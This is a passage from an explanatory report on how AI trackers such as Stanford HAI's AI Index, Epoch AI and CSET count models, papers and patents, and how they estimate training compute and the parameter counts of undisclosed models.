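In eleven months, the total for 2024 rose from 61 to 98. The counts of 40 US and 15 Chinese models belong to the old total, so they are not comparable with figures from the 2026 edition. If Stanford HAI was right that releases had fallen in both countries, the revised counts for 2024 must have been at least 51 for the United States and 31 for China. In that case, the 2025 edition included fewer than half of the Chinese models from 2024 that Epoch AI would later consider notable.

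The world total appears to rise or fall depending on which columns a reader compares. It rises 56% between the 2025 and 2026 editions, from 61 to 95. It falls 3% within the February 2026 snapshot, from 98 to 95, and rises 4% within the April snapshot, from 98 to 102.

The 56% rise is the least reliable of these comparisons as a measure of growth in model releases, because it also includes any improvement in how quickly Epoch AI finds models. Comparing years within one snapshot avoids that problem but tends to undercount the latest year, because Epoch AI has had less time to find that year's models. The seven models added to the 2025 total by April are about what one would expect from this delay, and the total may well rise further.

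Stanford HAI did not update the text to match when it published the correction. The corrected version still states that releases fell in all major areas, and its overview still describes 2025 as having fewer notable models than 2024. That description is now wrong, because the corrected totals are 98 for 2024 and 102 for 2025. Releases could still have fallen in the United States or China if their revised 2024 counts were above 59 and 35, respectively.

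Delays may also affect some countries more than others. Stanford HAI's 2025 edition listed no notable models from 2024 that came solely from universities, whose work is slow to gather citations. A country will look weaker in the first count of a year than in later ones if its notable models come mostly from universities or if its models get little attention in the English-language press.

Revisions can lower a count as well. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the total for 2018 fell from 51 to 37, and those for 2017, 2019 and 2020 each fell by three or four. Epoch AI appears to have raised its citation threshold, which would lower these totals because many older academic models qualify through citations. But the reports don't give a reason, and Epoch AI could also have removed models or changed their dates. A chart that combined figures for 2018 from the 2025 edition with figures for 2025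 from the 2026 edition would mix two lists, and possibly two definitions of "notable".

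## What do CSET's datasets and Papers with Code measure?

CSET's datasets cover AI research rather than models, and Papers with Code covered test results. Stanford HAI's 2026 report says that China leads in AI research while the United States leads in notable models. These two claims rest on different kinds of data, because most AI papers never introduce a model that anyone tracks.

### How CSET finds AI papers

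The databases that CSET merges overlap heavily. A paper may appear on arXiv as a preprint, then in a journal, and again in a catalogue such as OpenAlex. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's software first strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from every title and abstract, so that small differences in formatting don't matter. It then treats two records as the same article if they meet any of these conditions:

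- they share at least two of the following: title, abstract, list of references, and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier);
- they share one of those, plus either the year or the authors' surnames;
- they have the same year and almost identical text in the title and abstract.

The second condition matches most preprints with their later journal versions, even if the year and DOI differ. But because the software ignores numbers, it would apparently also merge two annual reports by the same authors whose titles differ only in the year. A merged article takes the earliest year that any source gives, so a preprint from December 2023 that a journal published in 2024 counts towards 2023.

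CSET then identifies which articles are about AI, using a classifier trained on the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers and their subject tags, which authors choose and arXiv's editors revise. It ran the classifier on the rest of the corpus from 2010 onwards. ETO's *New features* calls the simpler method, keyword search, brittle because a search can miss an important term and researchers' vocabulary changes. Separate classifiers look for computer vision, language processing and robotics, and any article they tag also counts as AI. In tests for CSET's *Identifying AI Research*, a classifier trained on arXiv did much better than the alternatives on English-language papers.

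There is no official definition of an AI paper to check the results against, and people disagree about how to classify papers. When CSET researchers independently rechecked whether 256 articles were about AI safety, they agreed with the first judgment only 75% of the time.

The classifier works only on English text, so a Chinese paper can count only if it has an English title or abstract. About 68% of articles in the corpus have an English title and 41% have an English abstract, so the classifier has only a title to use for at least a quarter of the corpus.

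An article counts once for each country where an author's institution is located. About 21% of articles in the corpus have no author data, so they can't be assigned to a country. ETO warns that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete because its sources take time to add new papers.

### How the loss of CNKI changed the totals

CSET covered Chinese-language research much better when its corpus included China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a major database of Chinese academic work. CSET's *Counting AI Research* explains that CSET added CNKI because its other sources were mostly in English. CSET identified Chinese-language AI papers with a list of Chinese keywords.

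According to ETO, CSET and many other organisations outside China then lost access to some of the Chinese sources used in earlier versions of the corpus. The change log lists new data sources under 22 November 2023, which is probably when the corpus changed.

The effect appeared in the AI Index the following spring. By then CSET had dropped the CNKI and Dimensions databases and added OpenAlex, The Lens and Semantic Scholar. It had also replaced its classifier and limited the count to English-language papers. The last column below is calculated from the growth rate reported in each edition.

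| AI Index edition | Source and method | Publications in latest year | Implied figure for the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CSET, with CNKI and Chinese keywords | 496,010 (2021) | – |
| 2024 | CSET, without CNKI, English only, new classifier | 242,290 (2022) | About 240,000 (2021) |
| 2025 | OpenAlex, computer science only, CSO Classifier | 242,740 (2023) | About 203,000 (2022) |
| 2026 | OpenAlex, CSO Classifier | 257,890 (2024) | About 243,000 (2023) |

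The count for 2021 fell by more than half, from 496,010 in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) to about 240,000 in the next edition. Stanford HAI wrote in a footnote that the new numbers "differ slightly" from the previous year's.

The loss of CNKI may not explain the whole fall. The 2023 edition had 65,210 papers from preprint sites for 2021, while the 2024 edition had only 5,070 preprints for 2022, although both used arXiv as a source. The new classifier may have been stricter, or CSET may have changed how it labelled publication types.

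Long-run growth was similar in both datasets. The number of publications grew about 2.5 times from 2010 to 2021 in the old data and 2.7 times in the new. For conference papers, however, the 2023 edition reported a decline since 2019, while the 2024 edition reported a 39% rise between 2020 and 2021.

Some descriptions of the data were out of date. The main text of the 2024 edition still referred to "English- and Chinese-language" publications, although its appendix said that CSET had used an English-language subset. Our World in Data, a website that republishes CSET's yearly counts, used the same wording in *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025). By April 2026 it had corrected this in *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which warns that the data misses research published only in other languages.

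CSET changed the corpus again in 2025 by removing Web of Science, a commercial database, and with it about 7% of publications. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, the loss was fairly even across regions and fields. In the same update, CSET added more than 3.5 million links between articles and countries and corrected others, which lowered some publication counts. A country's total for 2020 can differ between versions of the Country Activity Tracker because CSET corrected where the authors worked.

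### What the AI Index uses now

Stanford HAI now uses software called the CSO Classifier to identify AI papers in OpenAlex. The software compares a paper's title and abstract with a list of 15,000 computer-science topics, looking first for exact matches and then for words with related meanings. It then removes topics that don't fit with the others and adds the broader fields that the remaining topics belong to.

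In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI applied the classifier only to papers that OpenAlex labels as computer science, and warned that this might leave out work in fields such as the social sciences. CSET looks for AI papers in every field, so a sociology paper that relies on machine learning could be in CSET's count but not Stanford HAI's, even though both organisations have it in their data.

The switch lowered the count for 2022 from 242,290 to about 203,000. The new count for 2023 was 242,740, which happened to be almost the same as the old count for 2022. A reader who compared the headline totals of the 2024 and 2025 editions would conclude that AI research had stopped growing, although the OpenAlex data shows growth of 19.7% in 2023.

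China's share has moved even more than the totals.

| Papers | China's share | Country unknown | China's share where the country is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal papers, 2021 (CSET with CNKI) | 39.8% | 6.9% | 42.7% |
| Conference papers, 2021 (CSET with CNKI) | 26.2% | 2.7% | 26.9% |
| All papers, 2023 (OpenAlex) | 23.2% | 20.7% | 29.2% |
| All papers, 2024 (OpenAlex) | 17.8% | 39.3% | 29.2% |

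In 2021, China had about 37% of journal and conference papers combined. In 2023, it had 23% of all papers in the OpenAlex data. The 2024 edition did not give China's share of publications, so readers can't tell from the AI Index how much of this drop came from losing CNKI and how much from the later move to OpenAlex.

China's share of all papers fell from 23.2% to 17.8% between 2023 and 2024 because the share with no known country nearly doubled, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in OpenAlex's records. Among papers whose country is known, China's share was 29.2% in both years. The American share fell from 9.2% to 7.3% of all papers, but rose slightly, from 11.6% to 12.0%, among those with a known country. These adjusted shares would mislead only if the papers with missing countries came disproportionately from particular places, which is possible because some countries' journals may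 supply poorer records than others.

Even researchers who use the same catalogue can reach very different figures. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) also uses OpenAlex, but puts China at nearly 36% of AI publications by 2025, twice the share Stanford HAI reports for 2024. The study divides credit for a joint paper among the countries involved, whereas Stanford HAI gives each country a full count, but this difference alone is unlikely to double China's share. If the study left out papers with no known country, the comparable Stanford HAI figure is 29%, and the rest of the gap could come from the later year, the counting rule or a different definition of AI.

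Researchers can test part of this because the Emerging Technology Observatory publishes CSET's tags for the papers in OpenAlex and updates them monthly. With these tags, they could run both classifiers on the same papers and measure how often the two disagree.

### Patents, investment and chips

CSET's patent data covers more than 360,000 AI-related inventions. The Emerging Technology Observatory explains that CSET and a partner company, 1790 Analytics, identify these inventions using keywords and the classification codes that patent offices assign. CSET groups all the documents about one invention into a "patent family" and counts the family once. If a company applies to patent a robot in China and later in the United States, CSET counts one patent and assigns it to China.

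CSET counts each AI patent under the place where the inventor first applied, which may not be the inventor's own country. An American company that files first in Europe adds to Europe's total. CSET considers the place of first filing a good proxy for nationality, but the totals don't measure how many AI patents Americans own.

Patent totals also changed between editions of the AI Index. The 2024 edition, which used CSET's data, reported 62,264 granted patents for 2022. The 2025 edition's figures imply about 94,500 for the same year. Part of the increase may come from later grants. CSET dated a patent from its earliest documents, so a patent granted later could still count toward 2022, and about two-thirds of that year's applications had not yet been granted. The 2026 edition uses PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's database, which was also one of CSET's sources.

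CSET's investment figures start from Crunchbase's records of investment in privately held companies. CSET publishes one total for deals whose value is public and another that adds estimates for the rest. Neither includes investment in companies listed on a stock exchange, so both leave out the largest technology companies, such as Microsoft and Google. These companies pay for many of the largest data centres, so CSET's totals are a poor guide to what a country spends on compute.

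CSET's figures for cross-border investment need even more care. Deals usually have several investors, who rarely disclose how much each paid, so CSET counts the whole deal for every country that took part. If a French fund puts $1 million into a $100 million deal for an American start-up, the full $100 million counts as investment with French participation.

CSET's main hardware resource is the Supply Chain Explorer, which covers the inputs, companies and countries involved in making advanced chips. It can help a government work out which foreign suppliers a chip factory depends on. It doesn't count the AI chips in use or record who owns them.

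CSET also identifies research on large language models and on chip design and manufacturing. For these subjects it uses a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, instead of a classifier trained on arXiv. Gemini first summarizes a paper in one sentence from its title and abstract. In response to a second prompt, it then classifies the work as relevant to developing language models, to chips or to neither. CSET considers a paper for the language-model category only if it already has the AI tag, and for the chip category only if it belongs to a field such as physics or engineering.

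One language-model paper can introduce several models, and many introduce none, so counting papers does not show how many models exist. CSET does not appear to publish a list of AI models or an estimate of any country's compute.

### Papers with Code

Papers with Code built its leaderboards from individual test results. Each entry listed a task, a dataset, a metric and a score, with links to the paper that reported the result and to any published code. An entry might record that a model classified images from the ImageNet dataset with 91% accuracy. Sorting the entries for one dataset by score produced a leaderboard, and sorting them by date showed how the best score had changed over time.

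Readers could use Papers with Code to find out who held the best published score on a test, when they achieved it, and whether other people could run their code. The scores came from the papers themselves, so the fairness of a comparison depended on how each team did its testing. Two teams might have used different amounts of training data, or given their models different numbers of attempts at each question.

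Papers with Code had no systematic record of training compute, so two models with the same accuracy could sit next to each other on a leaderboard even if one had needed a thousand times as much computation. Models without papers were also a growing problem, because a model announced in a blog post or offered only as a paid service could beat the listed record and never appear. The number of entries was not a count of models either, since a model tested on ten datasets could have ten results and one that nobody had tested on a listed dataset had none.

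Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed Papers with Code on about 24 or 25 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*. CodeSOTA runs a competing service, so it has an interest in presenting the old one as gone. It says that the old address now leads to Hugging Face and that the interface other programs used to fetch the data is no longer maintained. An archive of papers, datasets, methods and test results remains on the code-sharing site GitHub. Readers can still use it to find who held a record in 2022, but its rankings are current only to mid-2025 at best.

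In 2026 Niels Rogge, who works on Hugging Face's open-source team, launched a new version of Papers with Code at a different web address. AI agents read papers and build the leaderboards, and at launch Rogge was checking the results himself. The agents had by then read only prominent papers that Rogge knew had record scores, such as those for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. A model may therefore be missing from a new leaderboard only because no agent has read its paper yet. Agents can read far more papers than volunteers could, but they can also take a number from the wrong row of a table, and one person can't check thousands of results.

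The new site fixes some of the old one's weaknesses. It accepts papers that are not on arXiv. For tests of coding agents, it also has reports on the "harness", the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. The same model can score quite differently with a different harness, so scores are hard to compare without that information.

The closure left Epoch AI with one fewer place to look for new models. Its staff may also find it harder to check whether a benchmark has enough submissions to count as recognised. A public leaderboard made that easy, and the archive doesn't cover benchmarks created after July 2025.

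CSET probably lost little, because its other sources should have most of the papers that Papers with Code linked to.

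## How is training compute estimated, and how far apart can two methods land?

When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI's staff either count the arithmetic operations that the model's design requires or work out how many the chips performed in the time they ran. If they lack the details for either method, they compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known.

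For well-documented models, the first two methods often agree to within 40%. But one wrong input, such as a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count instead of its active parameter count, can make an estimate wrong by a factor of 30.

### Counting the operations

The usual formula for a language model's training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token, added over two passes. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about 2 FLOP, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, in which the software works out how to improve the parameters, takes about 4 FLOP, because at each layer the software calculates both how to change that layer's parameters and how much of the error came from the layer before.

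The formula is a shortcut for adding up the arithmetic in every layer. Epoch AI's documentation on these methods, *Estimation*, works through the full sum for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. A forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token. The researchers trained the model for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each. Multiplying these together, then by three to include the backward pass, gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP.

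The shortcut gives 9.6 × 10^18 for the same model, over a third more. About 62 million of the model's 213 million parameters are in tables that store the numbers for each word, and looking these up takes almost no arithmetic. Such tables are a much smaller share of a large model, so the shortcut is more accurate for large models.

The shortcut can also give too low a figure, because it omits part of the work of comparing each token with the others in the text, which grows with the length of the text and not only with the number of parameters. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the training of DeepSeek-V3 at 250 billion FLOP per token, while the shortcut gives 222 billion. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, the two figures are 2,448 billion and 2,430 billion, less than 1% apart.

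Some developers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single operation, which halves their total. Epoch AI counts them as two, as chip makers usually do.

### Working from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, each chip's peak speed, and utilization, which is the share of that peak the chips achieved. For example, OpenAI reported that it trained iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. A V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. Epoch AI took the V100's peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second and assumed 30% utilization. With 86,400 seconds in a day, this gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

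Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% of peak, but the exact utilization is rarely available. Epoch AI records its preferred measure of utilization for only 63 of its 3,731 models. Its staff usually have to assume a value, so they prefer to count operations when they can.

Utilization can also be defined in two ways. Training software may discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. "Hardware FLOP utilization" includes this repeated work, while "model FLOP utilization" leaves it out. An estimate based on hardware FLOP utilization can therefore be higher than an operation count even if every input is correct.

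### Comparing test scores

If a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its training hardware, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. Staff collect results on many benchmarks for models with known compute, and fit an S-shaped curve for each benchmark to show how scores rise with compute. They then use the curves to estimate how much compute would normally produce the new model's scores. To check the curves, they hold out some results and see whether the estimates remain reasonable. They may also adjust the estimate using what is known about the developer's chips.

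*Compute-intensive models*, an Epoch AI table with entries up to March 2025, lists 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a figure obtained with this method.

The method assumes that the new model turned compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used for comparison. If its developer found a more efficient way to train it, the estimate will be too high. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI reduced this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since they already assume a relationship between the two.

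### One model, two methods

Meta published enough about Llama 2-70B for Epoch AI to use both of the main methods. The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, going through the data once:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Meta also reported 1,720,320 hours of work by Nvidia A100 chips, which have a peak speed of 311.84 trillion FLOP per second. With 3,600 seconds in an hour and an assumed utilization of 40%, the hardware method gives:

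311.84 trillion × 1,720,320 × 3,600 × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The two results are 9% apart, and Epoch AI recorded 8.1 × 10^23, about halfway between them. It labels the entry "Confident", which means accurate to within a factor of three.

Epoch AI also lists a utilization of 41.9% for this model. Dividing the recorded compute by what the chips could have done at peak speed gives the same figure, so staff probably calculated the utilization from the compute estimate. If they did, it isn't separate evidence for the 40% assumption.

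The methods agree less well for some other models in *Compute-intensive models*. All figures below are in FLOP.

| Model | Counting operations | Hardware method | Higher ÷ lower | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B (Meta) | 8.4 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 1.1 | 8.1 × 10^23 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1.03 × 10^24 | 1.2 | 9.3 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
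| xTrimoPGLM-100B (a protein model) | 6.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.7 | 6.2 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3-8B (Meta) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 2.6 | 7.2 × 10^23 |

Staff say they prefer the operation count, but they used the hardware figure for DeepSeek-V3 and an average of the two for Phi-4.

For Llama 3-8B, staff assumed that each chip averaged 400 trillion FLOP per second, but noted that they weren't confident this speed applied to such a small model. The two methods would agree if the chips had averaged 154 trillion.

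Close agreement between the two methods can also be weak evidence that an estimate is right. For SenseChat, a model from the Chinese company SenseTime, both methods give 3.89 × 10^24 FLOP. The hardware estimate assumes the company used its entire cluster for 30 days at 30% utilization. The operation count assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. Since the training time and the number of tokens are both guesses, the match doesn't confirm either.

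### Utilization and number format

DeepSeek disclosed DeepSeek-V3's active parameters, training tokens and chip-hours, yet published estimates of the model's training compute range from 3.3 × 10^24 to 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Method | Peak FLOP per second | Utilization | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting operations | Not needed | Not needed | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Hardware, Epoch AI's main estimate | 1.513 × 10^15 | 30% | 4.6 × 10^24 |
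| Hardware, LessWrong estimate | 1.4 × 10^15 | 40% | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| Hardware, Epoch AI's upper bound | 1.513 × 10^15 | 50% | 7.6 × 10^24 |

The inputs for the third row come from *artemium's shortform*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong. All three hardware estimates start from about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips.

The hardware method would match the operation count only if utilization were about 22%, well below the usual range. By comparison, Willison's *deepseek v3* gives 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1-405B. With the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta reported, that implies a utilization of about 35%.

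The low figure for DeepSeek-V3 probably has to do with number format. Chips do arithmetic faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, and 8-bit arithmetic typically runs about twice as fast as 16-bit. The table lists peak speeds for 8-bit numbers, but DeepSeek used them for only part of the work and 16- or 32-bit numbers for the rest, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*, so its chips could not have averaged the 8-bit peak. Using half that peak for the whole run would give 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilization, which is below the operation count. The right peak for a mixed run is between the 8-bit peak and half of it.

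Some of the gap also arises because the chip-hours cover DeepSeek-V3's full training, while the operation count covers only the first and longest stage.

An unreported number format can matter even more for older models. MedBERT, a medical model, was trained on one V100 for a week. Its paper doesn't report the format or whether training used the chip's specialised circuits for AI arithmetic. Epoch AI says these missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

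Staff don't adjust a finished estimate for number format, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a more precise 32-bit one.

### Total or active parameters

The inactive parameters of a mixture-of-experts model do no arithmetic for a token, so an operation count should use only the active ones.

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Thompson (2026) lists 1.6 trillion total parameters, 49 billion active ones and 33 trillion tokens:

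- with total parameters, 6 × 1.6 trillion × 33 trillion = 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP;
- with active parameters, 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Only the second is right. The first is 33 times as high, and would make DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training run nearly two-thirds the size of Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and describes as the largest known run. The token count matters much less here. DeepSeek gives it as "more than 32T", and using 32 trillion instead of 33 trillion lowers the result by only 3%.

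The size of the error depends on the model, so no single correction works for all. In a gallery of model designs, Raschka lists the share of parameters used per token as 17.1% for the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.2% for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Using total parameters would overstate their compute by factors of about 6, 18 and 31.

Estimates can differ even when they use the active parameter count. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large has 52 billion active parameters and was trained on 7 trillion tokens, which gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP with the usual formula. Tencent proposed a more detailed formula for this model, with a multiplier of 9.59 instead of 6 and a small extra term. It gives 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and *Compute-intensive models* uses that figure.

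### Thompson's ALScore

Thompson's Models Table gives each model an "ALScore", which Thompson calls a quick and dirty measure of its power. The score is calculated by dividing the square root of parameters × tokens, both in billions, by 300. Thompson considered any model that scored at least 1 powerful by mid-2023 standards.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so its score can be converted into compute. Squaring the score and multiplying by 5.4 × 10^23 gives the same result as the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Because the score takes a square root, a dense model with 100 times the compute has only 10 times the score.

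The conversion fails for mixture-of-experts models because the score uses total parameters.

| | Llama 2-70B | Llama 3.1-405B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion | 49 billion |
| Tokens | 2 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 33 trillion |
| ALScore | 1.2 | 8.4 | 24.2 |
| FLOP converted from the score | 8.4 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
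| FLOP from active parameters | 8.4 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^24 |

Ranking models by ALScore doesn't rank them by training compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores nearly three times as high as Llama 3.1-405B but took only about a quarter as much compute to train. The score may still reflect how much a model can store, since Thompson treats total parameters as a measure of its full capacity. The paid version of the table now also lists active parameters, so its readers can estimate training compute themselves.

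### Repeated passes over the data

The formula needs the number of tokens the model processed in training, which can be much larger than the number in the dataset. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens, but only about 3.3 trillion were unique. The model went through its 290 billion tokens of synthetic text, written by other AI models, nearly 14 times. Using the dataset size would give 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 8.4 × 10^23, a threefold underestimate.

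A reader who takes a dataset's size from Stanford HAI's charts could make this mistake, because Stanford HAI doesn't count repeat passes. Epoch AI has a separate field for the number of passes but fills it in for only 22% of models.

*Compute-intensive models* gives dataset size in words for some models, including Llama 2-70B, and in tokens for others, such as Llama 3.1-405B. It counts a token as three-quarters of a word, so it lists 1.5 trillion for Llama 2-70B, although Meta used 2 trillion tokens. Putting 1.5 trillion into the formula, which takes tokens, would make the compute estimate 25% too low.

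### What counts as part of a training run

Developers usually train a language model in stages. They normally start with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, come later. A developer can skip most of the pre-training by starting from a finished model.

Epoch AI's documentation gives two slightly different rules for what counts as training compute. According to *Estimation*, it covers pre-training and any base model, while fine-tuning has its own column. The guide to the database's fields defines it as pre-training plus fine-tuning. The entries in *Compute-intensive models* don't all follow the same rule either.

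| Model | Recorded FLOP | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.17 × 10^24 | The base model, DeepSeek-V3, and 6.1 × 10^23 of later training |
| NVLM-D 72B (Nvidia) | 3.02 × 10^24 | The base model, Qwen2-72B, but not 2.5 × 10^22 of fine-tuning |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 3.51 × 10^24 | Pre-training only |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (Alibaba) | 1.07 × 10^24 | 5.5 trillion tokens of code and text, but no base model |

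The omission hardly matters for NVLM-D, where fine-tuning adds less than 1%. It could matter for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning. Its entry lists the same compute as Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary language model, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning.

Alibaba describes Qwen2.5-Coder as the result of continued pre-training, which suggests that it started from an existing model. If that model was Qwen2.5-32B, including its training compute would raise Qwen2.5-Coder's total from 1.07 × 10^24 to about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The table lists Qwen2.5-Coder as the base of QwQ-32B, and most of QwQ-32B's compute should come from its base, but the compute recorded for Qwen2.5-Coder is less than a third of that recorded for QwQ-32B.

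Including the base model's compute is reasonable for measuring how much compute went into a model's abilities, but misleading for measuring how much a company used on one project or for adding up several models. DeepSeek's later training for R1 took only about an eighth of R1's recorded total. Adding the entries for V3 and R1 gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but DeepSeek used 5.2 × 10^24 for the pair, because R1's entry already includes V3.

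Compute for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate than compute for pre-training. The model writes many answers, which takes only forward passes, at about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Software then scores the answers and uses some or all of them to adjust the model. Counting operations therefore requires both the number of tokens the model wrote and the number used for training. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a copy of Epoch AI's data, has a column for post-training compute (everything after pre-training) as well as the one for fine-tuning.

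These choices can decide whether a model passes a threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP covers only pre-training and is 3% below 10^25. DeepSeek then trained separate expert models for different subjects, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and combined them into one. Counting this work could easily take the model over 10^25. A more exact count of the pre-training could also take it over, if the usual formula underestimates the compute by as much as it did for DeepSeek-V3.

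### Two models whose figures differ between trackers

Trackers tend to agree on a model's training compute when its developer has published a figure. Otherwise, their estimates can differ by a factor of two or more, even if the model's other details are public.

For example, a volunteer-edited online list of language models gives Llama 2-70B's training compute as 21,000 petaFLOP-days. A petaFLOP-day is a day of computing at 10^15 FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so the list's figure equals 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 2.2 times the figure Epoch AI recorded.

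The list gives 3.3 million chip-hours for the model, but that was Meta's total for the whole Llama 2 family. According to Epoch AI's notes, the 70-billion-parameter model took 1.72 million of those hours, so using the family's total nearly doubles the estimate. The rest of the gap probably comes from utilization, because the list's figure matches 3.3 million hours at about 49%, whereas Epoch AI used 40%.

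The gap is larger for Megatron-Turing NLG, a dense model with 530 billion parameters that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2021. The same list gives 38,000 petaFLOP-days, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Compute-intensive models* records 1.17 × 10^24, and its notes also include a figure of 9,938 petaFLOP-days, or 8.6 × 10^23. The highest figure is nearly four times the lowest.

The lowest figure is what the usual formula gives for the 270 billion tokens that the developers reported. The highest is close to what 3 million A100-hours would produce at peak speed, so whoever calculated it probably left out utilization. The notes don't show how anyone arrived at the middle figure. It is close to the 1.14 × 10^24 that the formula would give if the software had thrown away intermediate results and recalculated them with an extra forward pass, which would raise the multiplier from 6 to 8.

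## Where do estimates for undisclosed models conflict?

One of the widest disagreements is over o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. Thompson's Models Table puts it at 200 billion parameters. The first version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated 3.5 trillion, over 17 times as many. The method had mistakes, and the corrected version implies about 1.3 trillion.

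OpenAI hasn't published the number, so nobody outside the company can confirm which estimate is right. The estimates differ largely because they use different evidence. Thompson combines several kinds, including prices and private information. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, used prices and speed. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the company Pine AI, tests how many questions about obscure facts a model answers correctly.

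### How Thompson estimates a size

Thompson describes five kinds of evidence, and outsiders can fully check only one of them.

| Evidence | How Thompson uses it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token | A model with more active parameters costs more to run | The price, but not the developer's profit margin |
| Test scores | A jump in scores between generations suggests a larger model and more training | The scores, but not how Thompson turns them into a size |
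| Chip supply and demand | The chips available and the number of users limit how large a model can be | Some of it, from company announcements |
| Open models | Published sizes show what a model with similar scores might need | All of it |
| Private information, rumours and news | Contacts at AI companies supply details that sometimes directly shape an entry | News reports, but not the private information |

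Thompson gives no formula for combining these, so two people with the same evidence could arrive at different sizes. With the stated margin of error, an entry of 2 trillion means roughly 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion if Thompson is off by a factor of two. The table prints estimates in italics and disclosed figures in regular type, but this distinction is easily lost when someone copies the numbers into a chart.

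The paid version of the table adds a confidence grade to every estimate. A paid newsletter contains the detailed working for some models, and Thompson (2024) gives o1's total training time only to institutional clients. Thompson therefore has a commercial interest in the estimates looking accurate, and the page that explains the method also promotes the paid table.

### Erdil's estimate from price and speed

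*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters. Unlike most of Thompson's estimates, this one was published with the reasoning behind it.

In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. It served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second, while GPT-4 Turbo, an intermediate model, reached about 55 at most. Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model to calculate the cost of running GPT-4, and smaller versions of it, on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. GPT-4 would have to be about an eighth of its size to match GPT-4o's speed and price. Erdil assumed that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, which suggests roughly 200 billion for GPT-4o.

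Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Any error in the figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI has not confirmed, would also affect it. Erdil scaled GPT-4 down without changing its design, so the estimate depends on GPT-4o using about the same share of its parameters for each token. If it uses a smaller share, it could have more parameters in total and still be as cheap to run.

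Thompson cites Erdil's figure of 200 billion parameters as an independent check on the estimate for o1, but Erdil was estimating GPT-4o and gave no size for o1. Erdil's figure does support Thompson's estimate for GPT-4o, which is also 200 billion, and both put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 400 billion. Since both rely partly on prices, they could share an error if they misjudge how much profit the developers make.

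### Li's test of factual knowledge

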